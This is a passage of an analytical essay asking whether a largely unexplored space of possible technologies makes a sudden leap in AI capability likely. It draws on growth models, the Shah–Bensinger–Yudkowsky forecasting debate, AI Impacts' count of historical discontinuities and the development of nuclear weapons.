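If the total number of draws grows by 4% a year and the exponent is 2, productivity grows by 2% a year. If the number of researchers stopped growing, total draws would grow by a smaller percentage each year, and productivity growth would fall towards zero.

The heavy tail in Kortum's model is compatible with smooth growth because the model's economy has so many products that good and bad luck average out. One product might suddenly become ten times better while overall productivity rises by its usual 2%. Steady growth in the whole economy is therefore weak evidence against jumps in particular technologies.

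More detailed data also show that progress is getting harder. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results in various industries, products and firms, and found that research productivity was falling sharply. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

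"Harder to find" refers to percentage gains. Transistor density had grown about a millionfold by the mid-2010s, so each researcher was adding far more transistors than before. Still, the finding counts against the expectation that having many untried options makes progress easy. Chip designers had an enormous number of untried designs throughout, yet each doubling took more work than the last.

Kortum's model leaves out that inventions are combinations of earlier ones, which is why the space is so large. In Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998), inventors pair existing ideas, and each successful pair becomes an ingredient for further pairs. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of this kind, gives the example of a society that starts with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs. If 1% of those are good, it gains 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 6,076 untested pairs,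 which yield another 61.

There are about 1.6 million untested pairs by the fifth round and 153 million by the sixth. If each test cost $1 million, the entire US economy of 2020 could have paid for 21 million tests a year, enough for the fifth round but far too few for the sixth. From then on, growth depends on how much testing people can afford, so having more untested pairs makes no difference. Weitzman concludes that our ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth much more than a shortage of potential ideas does.

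In Weitzman's model, once there are more untested pairs of ideas than a society can test, adding more does not speed up progress. A society that has 153 million untested pairs and can test only 21 million of them would progress no faster with 153 billion pairs, if the proportion of good ones stayed the same.

Jones assumed that ideas are combinations, as Weitzman did, and that their quality varies at random, as Kortum did, but he replaced Kortum's heavy tail with a thin one. The thin tail captures an objection from the economist George Akerlof. When Romer presented his calculations of the number of possible combinations at an early seminar, Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of them weren't useless, like chicken ice cream.

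If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2ᴺ possible recipes. With an exponential tail, the best of them grows in proportion to the logarithm of their number:

*best ≈ ln(2ᴺ) = 0.69 × N*

When the number of ingredients doubles from 100 to 200, the number of recipes is squared, from about 10³⁰ to about 10⁶⁰, but the quality of the best recipe only doubles. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, then the quality of the best recipe does too. Recipes become rarer so quickly as quality rises that even this explosion in their number produces only steady growth in quality.

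A distribution with a different tail gives a completely different result. For several distributions that Jones discusses, the table shows the score that an average of one recipe in the whole set would beat.

| Distribution of quality | With 100 ingredients | With 200 ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz (thinner than exponential) | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Normal (the bell curve) | 11.5 | 16.4 |
| Exponential | 69 | 139 |
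| Pareto, exponent 2 | 10¹⁵ | 10³⁰ |

With a Pareto tail and this many draws, productivity would have exploded long ago. Real economies could have grown steadily because the tail is thin and the number of draws grows faster than exponentially, as Jones suggests, or because the tail is heavy and the number of draws grows only exponentially, as Kortum suggests.

Jones tries to decide between these explanations by counting patents. If the tail is thin, each record is a small improvement, so steady growth requires more and more records each year, whereas a constant number each year is enough if the tail is heavy. Kortum had pointed out that American inventors received about 40,000 US patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. By 2019 the figure was 186,000, or 390,000 including foreign inventors. Changes in patent law may explain part of the rise. But Jones also cites a count of breakthrough patents,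 defined as those unlike earlier patents but similar to later ones. That count quadrupled between 1900 and 1980, before the main legal changes.

This is decent evidence that most inventions in the economy come from something like a thin tail. It doesn't rule out a heavy tail in a particular field, since a few such fields would hardly affect the total number of patents.

Jones's explanation requires researchers to somehow assess 2ᴺ recipes. If quality follows a bell curve, according to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, it takes two attempts on average to beat a score of 0, about six to beat a score of 1, and more than 3 million to beat a score of 5. If each attempt cost real money, progress would slow. Jones replies that people can dismiss a bad recipe, such as chicken ice cream, without making it, much as chess grandmasters find strong moves without considering every line of play. This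 seems right, but it means the model works only if inventors don't really search at random.

### Real search is not random

A purely random model fits Moore's law badly. The number of researchers doubled roughly every ten years, while transistor density doubled about every two. If each researcher makes a constant number of draws, Kortum's formula then requires an exponent of about 0.2. With a tail that heavy, 63% of record-breaking chips would have been at least ten times as dense as the previous record, but density actually rose in modest steps. Each researcher may have made more draws as tools improved, but the main explanation is surely that engineers started from the latest chip and knew where to look for the next improvement.

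*Innovation as a search process* describes a simple way to add this to the model. As technology improves, researchers stop considering obsolete ideas, so the worst idea they would try gets better. Suppose the worst new idea is always 90% as good as the current best, and the Pareto exponent is 11, which makes large improvements extremely rare. About 31% of new ideas are then improvements, by 10% on average, however advanced the technology becomes. A constant number of researchers could sustain rapid exponential growth, with practically no chance of a tenfold leap. Search that is good at finding improvements can therefore make progress both faster and smoother.

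*Inventing by combining pre-existing technologies* (Clancy, 2018) models two opposing forces in invention. As inventors learn which technologies go together, new combinations become feasible, but inventors tend to use the best ones first, so these gradually run out. The paper tests the model on more than 80 years of US patents, using sets of three technologies that inventors combined.

Modeling search as random draws is also misleading when similar designs have similar quality. Jones treats every recipe as independent, but acknowledges that recipes with many ingredients in common might not be. If they aren't, a million variations on one design may amount to only a few independent draws, so a field can look thoroughly searched when it isn't. But researchers who find one good design can look for others like it, as chemists did when the lanthanum superconductor led them to the yttrium one. Progress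 therefore tends to come in bursts when good designs are clustered, with quiet periods while everyone searches in a poor area.

### When a new component opens up a region

A new component can make many designs possible at once. *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* (Fink, Reeves and colleagues, 2016) studied this using 56,498 recipes made from 381 ingredients. A cook with a random third of the ingredients can make only 597 of the recipes on average, or about 1%, because a recipe is possible only if the cook has everything in it. The cook can make about a third of the recipes with one ingredient, a ninth of those with two, and very few of those with ten.

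Tripling the number of ingredients in a small kitchen makes about 95 times as many recipes possible. The extra recipes are mostly complicated ones, so an ingredient's usefulness depends on what else is in the kitchen. Cayenne appears in 7,950 recipes and cocoa in 4,801, but cayenne recipes are more complicated, with 10.6 ingredients on average compared with 7.2 for cocoa. Cocoa is therefore about twice as useful in the small kitchen, and someone who judged cayenne there would underestimate how useful it is in a larger one.

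Fink and colleagues also compared strategies for choosing ingredients. Picking those that allow the most recipes now gives about twice as many recipes at first as picking those that will be more useful in a fuller kitchen. Later, the far-sighted strategy gives twice as many. The differences were larger for 1,158 software products and the 993 tools developers used to make them. Both strategies beat an arbitrary order, which is more evidence that random draws describe competent inventors poorly.

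But a single new component seldom transforms what can be made. For a cook who has every other ingredient, adding cayenne raises the number of possible recipes from 48,548 to 56,498, an increase of 16%. Fink and colleagues count recipes without rating them, so the new ones could be good or bad.

A finished technology can also act as a shortcut. In *The mathematical structure of innovation*, Fink and Teimouri (2019) give the example of GPS, which has three components if engineers can treat atomic clocks, satellites and receivers as ready-made units, but at least 13 if they have to start from more basic parts. If an engineer has a 50% chance of having any given component, the chance of having all three is 1 in 8, compared with 1 in 8,192 for all 13.

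Fink and Teimouri looked for such shortcuts in words, recipes and combinations of drugs. They replaced a group of components with a single unit and checked whether a random selection of components could now make more things. Among recipes, fewer than 10,000 of about 65 million ingredient combinations helped, and 97% of those were themselves complete recipes. After they had added the best pair as a new component 20 times, they could make 2 to 28 times as many things. If technology works similarly, a new region usually opens after someone has built a working technology, and other people may notice the technology in time to expect what comes next.

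### Slow growth followed by an explosion

If new components keep making other new components possible, growth can stay slow for a very long time and then suddenly accelerate. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) explains the Industrial Revolution this way. In the model, people modify single goods or combine two, three or four at a time, and each attempt has a small, fixed chance of producing a useful new good. This process never changes, but the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of goods, so a takeoff is eventually certain. On this view, the Industrial Revolution needed no special cause, and it was largely an accident that it began in England.

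In a numerical example from Steel and colleagues, a society with 10 items gains a new one about every ten steps. With 100 items it gains 1.7 per step, and with 500 it gains about 144. The first 90 additions take about 195 steps on average, and the number of items then goes to infinity within about 47 more. When each item also had a 1% chance of disappearing at each step, the number of items grew explosively in seven of ten runs, and every item died out in the other three.

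Such an explosion would astonish someone who lived through it and had extended the earlier trend in a straight line, even though the whole path is one smooth curve, like the hyperbola that fits world output. In practice, it would be difficult to know the curve's equation well enough to predict the date. Koppl and colleagues fitted their model to world output from the year 1 to 2015 by starting it with 50 or 88 kinds of goods, whereas Steel and colleagues estimate that people already had perhaps thousands of kinds of tools 5,000 years ago. The starting number is set to make the curve fit, so the model is an interesting explanation of why a takeoff might happen but is little help in predicting the next one.

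Real growth also has to stop following these equations eventually. *The TAP equation* (2022), a mathematical study of the same kind of model, uses the term "blow-up" for the point at which the number of objects becomes effectively infinite. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) mentions variants in which the ageing of older components can prevent this. Koppl and colleagues recall a 1960 article that extrapolated world population growth and found that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead been slowing since about 1970, because people began to have fewer children as they became richer.

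Koppl and colleagues also assume that every good that lasts adds value, and that output rises in proportion to the number of kinds of goods. These assumptions matter because Jones's calculation shows that if new combinations vary in quality and the distribution of quality has a thin tail, an explosion in their number may produce only steady improvement in the best one.

### When jumps are likely

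In these models, large and sudden advances are likely when the distribution has a heavy tail, a new region of the space opens up, or the number of trials suddenly rises.

Even with a heavy tail, a sudden large gain is often unlikely without much more searching. Suppose a field has made a million trials and will go on to make a billion. It should set about seven more records along the way. If the tail's exponent is 2, the chance that at least one record will be ten times as good as its predecessor is about 7%. If the exponent is 1, the chance is about 50%. With an exponential tail, it is practically zero. A forecaster who expects a leap from ordinary research therefore needs reason to think that the field's tail is very heavy.

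A newly opened region can produce a jump even if its tail is thin. Suppose the best of a million attempts in the old region scored 14.4, and a new component makes every design 10 units better. Each attempt in the new region has about a 1.2% chance of beating the old record, so beating it should take about 80 attempts. The best of a thousand attempts would average 17.5, a score that would have taken 22 million attempts in the old region. But if the new component adds only 5 units, researchers need about 12,000 attempts to beat the old record. They may take years or give up first, and other people would have time to see the new approach improving.

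The number of trials can rise suddenly because of cheaper experiments, more researchers or automation, including AI. Suppose a field has run 10,000 trials a year for a century, a million in total, and then raises the total to a billion in a single year. If scores have an exponential tail, the best score was recently rising by about 0.01 units a year and now rises by 6.9, which is nearly 700 years of progress at the recent rate. If they have a Pareto tail with an exponent of 2, the best result becomes about 32 times better. This is a jump over calendar time but not relative to the number of trials, so people who tracked that number could see it coming. If the technology was already close to a ceiling, the extra trials would achieve almost nothing.

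## Does the argument prove too much?

In 1700, people had tried almost none of the technologies that physics allows. We know that far better ones were possible because people have since developed railways, batteries, refrigerators and anaesthetics. The first three premises of the unexplored-space argument were therefore true of nearly every field in 1700. They were still true in 1900, and they are true of most fields now. If these premises made sudden large advances likely, ships, lamps, looms and ploughs should have seen many such advances.

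Most technologies have not improved in sudden leaps. An LED lamp gives several hundred times as much light as a candle for the same energy, but better oil lamps, gas lighting and several generations of electric bulb came in between. If the argument justified a 50% chance of a leap in any given field in any given decade, we would expect about 1,500 leaps across a hundred fields between 1700 and 2000. AI Impacts searched for large jumps in the history of technology and concluded that they are rare.

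Critics say the argument proves too much because anyone who had used it to predict sudden jumps in the past would have been wrong about almost every field. These critics can agree that the space of possible technologies is vast and that some undiscovered ones would be extremely valuable. But something besides the existence of untried possibilities must determine which fields see sudden jumps.

### How much is an unexplored space worth as evidence?

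Imagine 100 fields, of which 5 are about to jump, and suppose that all 100 are largely unexplored. If you learn that a particular field is largely unexplored, you have learned nothing that separates the 5 from the other 95, so the chance that it will jump is still 5%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the same answer:

*new odds = old odds × (share of jumping fields with the feature ÷ share of other fields with it)*

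Every field has the feature, so the ratio in brackets is 1 and the odds stay at 5 to 95. A feature would be more useful if 4 of the 5 fields that will jump had it, but only 19 of the other 95 did. Then 4 of the 23 fields with the feature would jump, which would raise the estimate to about 17%.

This version of the critique is slightly too strict, because some fields are close to their limits. If 30 of the 100 fields are like Vinding's electric motors and have almost no room to improve, all 5 jumps must come from the other 70. Learning that a field has plenty of room to improve then raises its chance of a jump from 5% to about 7%. That increase is small, and most people who argue about sudden jumps in AI already believe that AI has plenty of room to improve.

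A field could also be less explored than others. Suppose that few people have worked on 4 of the 5 fields that had jumps, and that the same is true of only 38 of the other 95. Learning that a field has had little attention would then raise the estimated chance of a jump to about 10%. This is hard to use as evidence for a leap in AI because, as Shah and colleagues point out, thousands of researchers and billions of dollars a year already go into improving general AI capabilities. Christiano's argument about crowded fields suggests that this investment makes a leap less likely, unless nearly all of those researchers are looking in the same place.

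The 5% is Shah's starting figure from the 2021 debate. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected in the comments on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* that his own count of past technologies gave a much higher base rate. The critique works with any starting figure. A forecaster who starts at 20% should also stay there after learning only that most possibilities are untried.

### Cheat codes and well-designed games

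Bensinger, who defended the possibility of a leap in that debate, accepted this view of history. He thought human history looks more like a well-designed game than a world where people find cheat codes, and guessed that everyone in the debate would agree. In the well-designed game, a character at level 100 easily beats one at level 1, but no level makes a character a god compared with those one level below. In the other world, somebody finds a cheat code that makes him an emperor or a god, everyone else eventually starts using it, and life is normal for perhaps 50 years until somebody finds the next one.

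He did mention one possible exception, humanity, which took over the world using general intelligence. He compared this to hearing rumours of a character who once did some very strange things in the game.

His opponents' confidence puzzled Bensinger. He could understand someone giving a world with sudden leaps a 25% chance and thinking 90% was absurd, but not how someone could get down to 5% just by observing that AI research is a fairly efficient market. Whether there is a short path to powerful AI depends on facts about computation. Those facts would be the same if steam engines had been twice as impressive, so he saw no physical mechanism that would force new technologies to start out weak.

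Shah replied that there are two ways to react if, in field after field, new discoveries rarely have a large immediate impact. One is to treat every field as a separate case, so that the pattern is no evidence about the next one. The other is to suppose that the pattern has some cause we haven't identified, and to expect it to continue until we learn otherwise. He asked whether it was so bad to posit one more unknown. Bensinger agreed that this was a valid form of argument, but doubted it was strong enough to justify so much confidence.

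Shah seems right that a pattern can be good evidence before anyone has explained it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain, and their patients were reasonable to expect it to work. But an unexplained pattern is riskier to rely on in unfamiliar conditions, because we don't know which conditions it depends on.

Shah and colleagues (2025) suggest a cause. When many people work on something valuable, the research divides into many smaller problems. Sometimes the solutions substitute for one another, so overall progress is roughly the sum of the contributions. If there are 100 equal contributions and one becomes ten times as large, the total rises by only 9%. In other cases, every problem has to be solved before the whole improves much. If a job has ten steps that each take an hour, an invention that makes one step instantaneous still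 leaves nine hours of work. Researchers also tend to solve the easier problems first, which makes a single insight with a large effect harder to find later.

This explanation answers Bensinger's question about mechanisms, because it depends on how people divide up their work, not on a law of physics that prevents large impacts. The pattern might fail if one contribution grew a thousandfold, since it would then outweigh the other 99 put together. That could happen if the distribution of improvements has a heavy enough tail. The pattern might also fail if one idea improved all the contributions at once, because averaging wouldn't smooth out the jump.

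Yudkowsky, who shared Bensinger's view, suspected that people who believe in gradual progress were deciding after the fact where their rule applied. His example was Steve Jobs. According to Yudkowsky, Jobs could not find anyone 90% as good as himself to take over Apple, even though there are billions of people and Apple could offer almost any salary. Yudkowsky thought that people who expect every successful AI project to have close rivals should also have expected Jobs to have close substitutes. He compared their rule to the claim that a coin always lands heads on "Heady occasions", when one test of a Heady occasion is whether the coin landed heads.

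Christiano answered that he was predicting future technological progress from past technological progress. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the debate, argued that people like Steve Jobs are rare because they combine several rare traits. If one person in a thousand has each of three unrelated traits, only about eight people alive have all three. That explains Jobs fairly well, but Yudkowsky was right to ask for a rule to apply in advance. A reasonable rule is to look at measures that many people are already trying to improve, as AI Impacts does. These include the performance of AI systems but not the number of people who could replace Jobs.

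### The superbomb and the bookshop

Bensinger also used a thought experiment to try to show that base rates can be nearly useless for a new kind of technology. In 1800, an alien announces that totally new physics will one day allow humans to build bombs that can destroy a city. The question is how likely the first such bomb is to also destroy the Earth, perhaps by igniting the atmosphere. Someone who relied on base rates would say this is very unlikely, because no invention had ever done anything like that. Bensinger thought this was clearly a mistake. The bomb's power depends on how it works, and you could learn almost nothing about that from a list of the largest ships and buildings of 1800.

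Shah thought a base rate was still the right place to start. If one in 20 past technologies had done something comparably extreme, he would start at about 5%. He would then move away from that figure on hearing "totally new physics", because that is a specific difference between this bomb and earlier ones. Even then, he wouldn't ignore past cases completely.

But Bensinger was comparing general intelligence with something that already exists, the human mind, and did not think it would need mysterious new physics. In the bomb story, this is like the alien saying that the bomb will work by processes found in the Sun. Shah replied that how much this clue matters depends on what people in 1800 knew about the Sun. If, for all they knew, the Sun was an ordinary fire, they could reasonably have expected fires and bombs to keep getting bigger until one bomb could destroy a city, with no surprises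 on the way. Nobody would expect anything strange when ordinary bombs first became large enough to demolish a football stadium.

A few decades later, people could have done better. Physicists measured the Sun's heat in the 1830s, and from this and its mass they could work out how long it would last if it were made of coal. With modern figures, the calculation is:

*2 × 10³⁰ kg × 3 × 10⁷ joules per kg ÷ 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts ≈ 1.6 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 5,000 years*

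Geologists of the time already thought that the Earth was much older than this. So the Sun could not be an ordinary fire, and a bomb that worked like the Sun might be very different from any earlier bomb. Nobody has a comparable calculation showing that the human brain works on different principles from artificial neural networks. Shah saw no reason to think that it does, so he stayed near 5%.

Bensinger tries to get around this with his bookshop analogy, which groups AI with humanity instead of with telescopes. But the customer in the analogy has visited many bookshops, whereas we know of only one species that took over the world with general intelligence. People also disagree about what else belongs in the category. Yudkowsky grouped natural selection, humans and AGI together, and Christiano asked why the group didn't also include present-day AI and *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species.

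Even if we accept the category, the human example is better evidence of a large impact than of a sudden one. Our species is about 300,000 years old and began farming about 12,000 years ago, so for 96% of our history we had roughly modern brains and no agriculture. That delay is short compared with evolution but very long compared with a human life. AI Impacts adds that evolution was not selecting for the things humans now do unusually well, such as science, so their sudden appearance is weaker evidence about a field where people are working hard on those abilities. AI Impacts also suggests that humans may owe much of their success to language and sharing innovations, rather than to much better individual minds.

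So the human example justifies taking the possible effects of general intelligence very seriously, and it answers anyone who thinks AI could never transform the world. But it is evidence for a sudden leap only if AI could go from modest to transformative abilities much faster than humanity did. That claim has to be argued from facts about AI development, because the number of untried technologies doesn't support it.

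### Would the critics have dismissed nuclear weapons?

The critique may also prove too much, because someone could have used it to dismiss the prospect of an atomic bomb. Explosives had improved gradually for centuries while most possible explosives remained untried, and then in 1945 a single bomb destroyed a city.

This would be a serious problem for a critic who said that leaps never happen. It is less of a problem for Shah's version, because a forecaster who starts at 5% and watches for specific differences would have found one more than 40 years before the bomb. In May 1903 Rutherford and Soddy, two scientists studying radioactivity, estimated how much energy a gram of radium gives off as it decays. They multiplied the energy of one emitted particle by the number of atoms in a gram, and allowed for the five stages of decay they knew about. The result was at least 100 million calories.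 Hydrogen burning in oxygen, which releases more energy for its weight than any other chemical reaction they knew, gives about 4,000 calories per gram of water produced:

*100,000,000 ÷ 4,000 = 25,000*

They concluded that radioactive change releases at least 20,000 times, and perhaps a million times, as much energy as any chemical change. They also thought that ordinary atoms probably contain similar amounts, and that this energy could explain how the Sun keeps shining.

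Suppose a forecaster in 1903 gave a 5% chance to a leap in explosives within 50 years, and then judged that a discovery like this was ten times as likely in a field that was about to jump as in one that wasn't. Her estimate should rise to about 34%. It shouldn't go much higher, because nobody knew how to release the energy quickly. Rutherford and Soddy estimated that less than a milligram of each gram of uranium would decay in a million years.

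Some people did see what it might lead to. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, although his bombs burned for days instead of exploding all at once (*Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). But in 1933 Rutherford said that anyone who expected to use atomic energy with the means and knowledge then available was talking "moonshine". This was true at the time, since nobody discovered nuclear fission until the end of 1938.

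Rutherford's remark set the physicist Leo Szilard thinking, and he soon had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Another page on the book's website, *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, describes how the physicist Isidor Rabi took the idea to Enrico Fermi, a leading expert on the atomic nucleus. Fermi first replied, "Nuts!" When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it."

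Yudkowsky and Soares use this story to warn against dismissing a technology because its consequences would be extreme. They ask what physical argument Fermi had for "Nuts!", and suspect that the idea just felt crazy to him. That is a fair criticism of the word, but it is harder to fault his 10% estimate. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, and we remember this conversation because this one happened. Szilard's early proposals also relied on nuclear reactions that would not have worked, so other physicists had reason to doubt him before the discovery of fission.

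The critique therefore survives the nuclear example, but only if its defenders treat 5% as a starting point, look at the details of each technology, and accept that some leaps will happen anyway. They may also get the decisive evidence late. Only six and a half years passed between the news of fission and the destruction of Hiroshima, so a forecaster who waited for that news would have had little time to prepare.

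### Retreating to a mere possibility

Defenders of the unexplored-space argument can also avoid the critique by claiming only the weak conclusion, that a sudden leap in AI capability is possible. This reply succeeds completely, because the long record of gradual progress does not refute that claim. But sudden leaps in umbrellas and glue are possible for the same reason, so we no longer learn anything about AI in particular from the argument.

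Holden Karnofsky, who helped found the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raised a similar worry in the *Conversation*. If he gave a leap in AI more than a 5% chance because nobody knows what undiscovered facts might allow, he didn't see how he could refuse the same odds to countless start-ups that promise to revolutionise their industries. A forecaster who gave each of 200 such start-ups a 5% chance would expect ten of them to succeed. Karnofsky pointed to the investor Peter Thiel, who has made a great deal of money but has also backed many companies with grand plans for physical technologies. As far as Karnofsky knew, none had come close to achieving its plans.

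Someone can still have good reason to prepare for a leap in AI and ignore one in umbrellas. A leap in AI could kill people or change who holds power, so even a small chance of it matters. Rabi's point is a good one, but it depends on the stakes and on some estimate of the probability, and we can't get either from the size of the unexplored space.

### What would set AI apart?

The argument supports the strong conclusion only if AI has a feature that most gradually improving fields lacked. Many proposed features don't meet this requirement. For example, some people expect a jump because a developer who has built one advanced AI system can cheaply run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts replies that this is true of almost all software, and that if it caused jumps "we would see them everywhere". When a company releases a better audio player, millions of people can copy it at once, but they already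 have audio players that are only slightly worse.

Another proposal is that an AI system has to match humans at every part of a job before it can replace them, and by then it will be far better at some parts. A self-driving car that is safe enough to sell might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could suddenly improve. AI Impacts objects that the same should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, yet large jumps are rare even though such replacements are common. New technologies also usually help people with parts of a job before they take over all of it.

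Shah and colleagues find arguments about thresholds the most convincing. For example, AI systems might gain many new abilities at once when their reasoning becomes coherent enough. Chain-of-thought prompting, a technique in which a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, is a small precedent. Its average results improve smoothly as models grow, but it helps only models above a certain size, because that is where it overtakes the older method. Shah and colleagues expect the effect of thresholds to be small, since other technologies have them too and still rarely improve in sudden jumps.

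A feature can also be unusual without making jumps likely. Some people think that intelligence depends on one simple idea that nobody has found yet. AI Impacts would find this a convincing argument for a jump if there were strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple among inventions, and if very simple inventions caused jumps more often than complicated ones. If simple inventions have mostly arrived gradually too, the simplicity of intelligence would not be a reason to expect a jump.

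Raising the probability of a jump from 5% to the 25% that Bensinger would have understood requires a feature about six times as common among fields that jumped as among those that didn't. Raising it to 50% requires a feature 19 times as common, so even if every field that jumped had it, no more than about one in 19 of the others could. Having many untried possibilities falls far short of this, because nearly every field has them. The use of AI to do AI research is a better candidate, because ploughs and steam engines could not help design their successors.

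## How often has technology advanced in sudden jumps?

The largest count of sudden jumps comes from AI Impacts, which spent several years searching for them in the history of technology. By 2020 its researchers had examined 38 measures of progress in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. They found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 39 of these were equal to at least a hundred years. Of the 38 measures, 20 had at least one jump, and 15 had at least one of a hundred years or more.

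These totals count some events more than once. A record-breaking tower, for example, can cause one jump in the height of buildings and another in the height of freestanding structures. The 88 jumps came from 63 events. For 48 of those events, the earlier data were too noisy or sparse for the researchers to be confident that the event had broken a trend. Of the 15 clear cases that remain, five were jumps of between 10 and 100 years of progress, and ten were jumps of more than 100 years.

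Ten large jumps is more than AI Impacts had expected. Its earlier overview mentioned only about five verified jumps of more than ten years' progress. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace (2020) describes the ten events and concludes that large jumps are more common than she used to think, "though still not that common".

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
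| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
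| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Yttrium barium copper oxide, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

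Most of these events have little to do with undiscovered possibilities. The pyramid and the *Great Eastern* were huge mainly because somebody wanted something that big and could pay for it. The German army used the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and Grace suggests such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

Four of the ten jumps are in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, a record that includes a technology only once it can make the whole trip. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the best ocean liner of 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes did not have the range until 1919. By then they were about four times as fast as the liners, so the record jumped even though aeroplanes had improved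 gradually over those sixteen years.

The missile is a similar case. A transatlantic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it can cross the ocean only if it starts at about 7,000 knots or more. Grace points out that someone who had plotted the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump. Of the events, only nuclear weapons and the superconductor depended on a recent and surprising discovery about nature.

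### A search for jumps finds jumps

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps rather than choosing its measures at random. It says it collected about 90 suggestions from friends, readers and people who answered questions online, and searched for images of graphs with abrupt rises. Discover magazine reported that the group was offering $50 to $500 for strong examples. The researchers then picked the cases that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable data, leaving about 50 suggestions unfinished.

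Twelve of the 38 measures, or 32%, had a clear jump of more than a hundred years. AI Impacts treats that figure as a loose upper limit on how common such jumps are in general, because the sample was skewed toward measures likely to contain them. Even in these measures, clear jumps of that size made up only 14% of all progress on average.

Several famous inventions were not clear jumps. Penicillin did not cause a sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, partly because doctors already had an effective but very unpleasant drug. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine for removing seeds from cotton, was 10 to 25 years ahead of a very uncertain trend. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 look like jumps of over a thousand years each, but that may only be because nobody recorded the machines that came before them.

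Missing records could explain many other apparent jumps. In *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, Park and Magee (2016) go further and conclude from earlier research that nobody has shown a statistically reliable jump in any technology's performance. They argue that steady progress can look like a leap if a field improves quickly and historians have only a few data points. That is a good reason to ignore most of the 48 doubtful events, but it doesn't explain the atomic bomb well, because there was no unrecorded series of earlier bombs with a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of its power.

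### The choice of measure

The Eiffel Tower represented a jump of about 10,000 years of progress at the previous rate in the height of the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years in the height of the tallest structure still standing. For more than four thousand years, nobody had built anything over 20% taller than the tallest pyramid, so the first record had hardly risen. The second had fallen when old cathedral spires collapsed and had then been rising again, which made the tower less of a surprise by that measure.

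The number of jumps also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. Across two measures of size, Royal Navy warships show 17 jumps of more than ten years' progress if the trend is assumed to be linear or exponential, and none if it is assumed to be hyperbolic.

AI Impacts also sorted its measures by how closely they match what people want from a technology. A "feature", such as the size of a ship, is desirable but isn't the main point. "Performance", such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day, is closer to the main point.

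| Kind of measure | Number of measures | Jumps of at least 10 years | Jumps of at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical features, such as the energy of a particle accelerator | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Everything else | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Features of products averaged 4.6 jumps each, and measures of their performance averaged 0.3. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this is because people look hard for ways to improve the things they care a lot about, and they usually find plenty of small ones. Few people were trying to fire a shell as high as possible in 1917, so a single project could put the altitude record 227 years ahead of its trend.

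This fits Christiano's argument about crowded fields, but the evidence is thin. It includes only six measures of performance, and the 16 features include several overlapping records for tall structures. Grace still lists as an open question whether jumps are rarer in measures that people are working hard to improve.

### Nuclear weapons

The usual way to compare explosives is to ask how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of the explosive. Over about a thousand years, chemists went from roughly 0.5 for early gunpowder to a little under 2. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki weighed about 4.7 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT:

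*21,000 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 4,500*

The improvement from 0.5 to 2 is two doublings, or one every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 is about 11 more doublings, which would have taken about 5,500 years at that pace. Using more exact figures, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump was equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The estimate stays above 3,000 years if the earlier trend is fitted differently. Progress then became even faster, and by 1960 the best bombs were 5 million times as powerful as TNT for their weight (Grace 2015, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*).

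The bomb was much less impressive in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920, and the same power from ammonium nitrate cost about $5,600. AI Impacts estimates that each additional early atomic bomb cost about $335 million and was equivalent to 20,000 tons of TNT, or $16,800 a ton. Dividing the whole cost of the Manhattan Project, which developed the bomb, among the nine bombs built by the end of 1946 raises the cost to $111,000 a ton.

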